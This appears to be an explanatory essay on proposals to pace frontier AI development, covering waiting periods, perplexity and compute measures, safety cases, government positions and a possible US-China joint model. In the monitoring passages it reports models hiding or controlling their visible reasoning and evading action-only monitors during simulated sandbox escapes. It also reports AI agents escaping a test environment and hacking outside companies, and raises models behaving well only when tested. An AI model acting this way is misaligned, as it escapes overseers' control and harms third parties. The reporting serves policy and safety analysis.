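On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Automated development means that AI systems do the research behind better AI. The signatories wanted a way to slow down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but they did not ask for a particular limit.

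In an essay on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies stay below a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each limit. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that neither essay provides for outside checks.

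Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on the same day as Altman and Brockman's proposal. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. The government could also block the training or use of models that crossed capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

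| | Employees' letter | Altman and Brockman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a step | Not settled | AI companies, by agreement | The US government |
| On what evidence | Not settled | Proof of sufficient safeguards | Company risk assessments, mandatory outside tests, and evaluators working inside the companies |
| Other countries | Part of an international effort | No government overseer, American or foreign | US law first, with separate talks with China |

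Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice, but Amodei's waiting period is definite enough to model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, would delay it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers would keep working with the previous model during the wait, and that model is only slightly worse.

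Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects the 60-to-90-day version to delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures agree fairly well, but both come from the AI Futures Project's models, so neither independently confirms the other.

The waiting rule would suit a joint model quite well. Members could use a new joint model from the first day for everything except AI research, so the model would still deter cheating. The rule would also slow the cycle in which each joint model helps researchers invent the methods behind the next one. But a covert project with ordinary access could ask for the same help, so the consortium would have to refuse AI research requests from everyone until the wait was over.

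### Measuring a step by how well a model predicts text

Any agreement on steps needs a measure of where the frontier is. OpenAI's candidate is perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If a test text has N tokens and the model gave probability pᵢ to the i-th one, the loss L is the average

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

and the perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

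According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI has tracked this score since at least 2019. Since GPT-3.5, the company has measured it on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. If the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from 2.7 to 2.1, so small differences in the score can separate very different models.

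Perplexity would appeal to a consortium mainly because developers can usually forecast a model's loss from smaller training runs. Members could therefore agree on a step before anyone trained the larger model. That would be much harder with a list of abilities, because some might appear unexpectedly.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan raised several objections on 4 December. Each company tests on its own code, so the companies' scores aren't comparable, and the scores leave out whatever a model learns after pretraining. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. If an agreement capped only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

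A consortium could largely solve the first problem. Each member could contribute secret text that the others had never seen, and testers could run the joint model on all of it in a sealed facility. They would measure loss per byte instead of per token, because different models divide text into tokens differently.

Kaplan's other objections matter more for a joint model, because a covert project's model could have worse perplexity and still be more capable after enough reinforcement learning. Testers would have to measure abilities as well as perplexity, and the agreement would have to limit later training as well as pretraining.

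The members would also have to measure capability fairly precisely. On Ho and colleagues' scale, ten times more computation raises a model's score by 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39. If testers overrated a joint model by 0.1 on that scale, a supposed tenfold lead would really be about 5.5-fold, and a hidden site would catch up four to six and a half months earlier than the members expected. They could allow for this by making the joint model somewhat larger than their calculations required.

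The AI Futures Project prefers to measure computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how much of it they use for customers, safety work and research on new capabilities, and that an independent auditor check the figures. Regulators could then cap the share for capabilities research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

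Such a cap could slow improvements in training methods and so prolong a joint model's lead. Members couldn't use it to determine how capable the joint model was, and auditors would see only the chips that companies declared.

### Whether anyone could show that a larger model is safe

Both OpenAI's plan and Amodei's would let a step go ahead once a developer had shown that its safeguards were good enough. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show this for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to let work continue, so Westover expects them to approve dangerous models.

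Lifland, who belongs to the same group, also thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable, but still wants the government to be able to block training because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

The best recent test of a safety argument gives Westover some support. METR's October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

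This is a problem for a joint model, which must be more capable than existing models to do its job. The main reason METR gave for thinking that Anthropic's models were safe would weaken with every step.

Monitoring may become weaker too. Many developers rely on reading the reasoning models write out before answering. The AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models were also more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that saw only their actions. The Institute concluded that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

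OpenAI says that it monitors everything its Astra models do, including their written reasoning, and that it will slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. If models write down less of their reasoning, though, this monitoring will catch less. Pachocki's milestone could then move further away as models improve.

Checking a model only once it is finished would also be too late for some risks. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies. Westover notes that rules that cover only deployment also ignore the possibility that a thief might take a model its developer had decided was too dangerous to use.

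A consortium could instead train its model in stages. Between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, it might stop at 2, 4 and 8 × 10^26 to test the unfinished model. Developers can stop a large run if they want to. Altman and Brockman say, for example, that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost".

But a hidden site would keep training during the three stops, and if each stop lasted 90 days, together they would use up roughly 40% to 60% of the 1.2 to 1.9 years for which the finished model would stay ahead of a hidden site with 10,000 H100s. The tests could reveal dangerous abilities before those abilities grew stronger, but they might miss a model that behaved well only because it knew it was being tested.

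Members might go ahead anyway, because a covert project could otherwise train an equally capable model with no checks. This is reasonable if they think such a project is likely and close to succeeding, though the joint model could be the smaller risk and still be unsafe. If they think a covert project is unlikely, they have little reason to take the chance.

### What governments have said

The American position is mixed. Amodei notes that the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence recommends steps across the industry similar to Anthropic's, which has let independent evaluators work inside the company. In early November 2026, President Donald Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* But on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust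 regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...*

A compute freeze would let foreign inspectors into American data centres, which is much more intrusive than most regulation. A government that opposes robust rules at home is unlikely to welcome it. But a treaty would satisfy Trump's condition about China more easily than American law alone, because it would hold China to the same limit.

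Amodei's legislation may not get far either. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that it got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

The planned US-China summit took place in September 2026, as part of a Chinese state visit hosted by Trump. Afterwards, Amodei praised the White House for steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Such a hotline might help each government tell an accident from an attack, but it doesn't limit anyone's training or give either country a right to inspect the other's chips.

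China has shown more public interest in a new international body than the United States has. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, which China suggested basing in Shanghai. He also offered to share Chinese AI with other countries, especially developing ones. These proposals would fit shared use of a model better than a ban on training one.

Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, in which Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

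The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the Compact could bring them into the same negotiation. A consortium would need rules on disclosure and independent checks in any case. But a cap on training and a shared model would require far more from governments than the four subjects Burnham listed.

### Whether shared access could bring the rivals together

China would gain a good deal from a joint model. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, and shared access would shorten even that lead. Westover adds that much of China's progress comes from following American work.

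An American slowdown could make the offer of a joint model more attractive to China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that it would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse methods to steal. A joint model might then be China's quickest way to better AI.

The United States would get a verified limit on Chinese training in return, but it might have to make the offer soon. If American companies stopped and Chinese companies managed to continue at the same speed, an American lead of six to twelve months would disappear within a year. After that, access to American technology would be worth much less to China.

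Many Americans would see the same facts as reasons to refuse. If China advances by following American work, sharing the strongest model would help it advance faster. Amodei supports talks with China on AI safety but wants to keep export controls on chips, and writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills that Amodei wants Congress to pass to restrain China: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

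Anthropic has a commercial interest here because a consortium would take over the most advanced part of its business. But distrust of China extends well beyond Anthropic, and OpenAI's leaders also describe the most capable AI as vital to national security.

Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much can be done without China. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", although his company, Anthropic, asked in June for a globally coordinated way to pause.

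Export controls are a much bigger obstacle to shared training than to shared use. Chinese engineers would need access to advanced American chips, and probably to American training methods, to work on the joint model as equals. People in China could use the finished model just by sending questions to a data centre outside the country. The controls also help a freeze, because they reduce the number of chips that a covert Chinese project could collect.

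A first agreement might therefore let China use a model that American companies had trained, if China limited its own training and let inspectors verify the limit. Washington could accept this without lifting its export controls, but Beijing would have less reason to agree, because the United States could still cut off access in a crisis. The deal would do little to prevent a covert project unless China also had some control over the data centres that ran the shared model.
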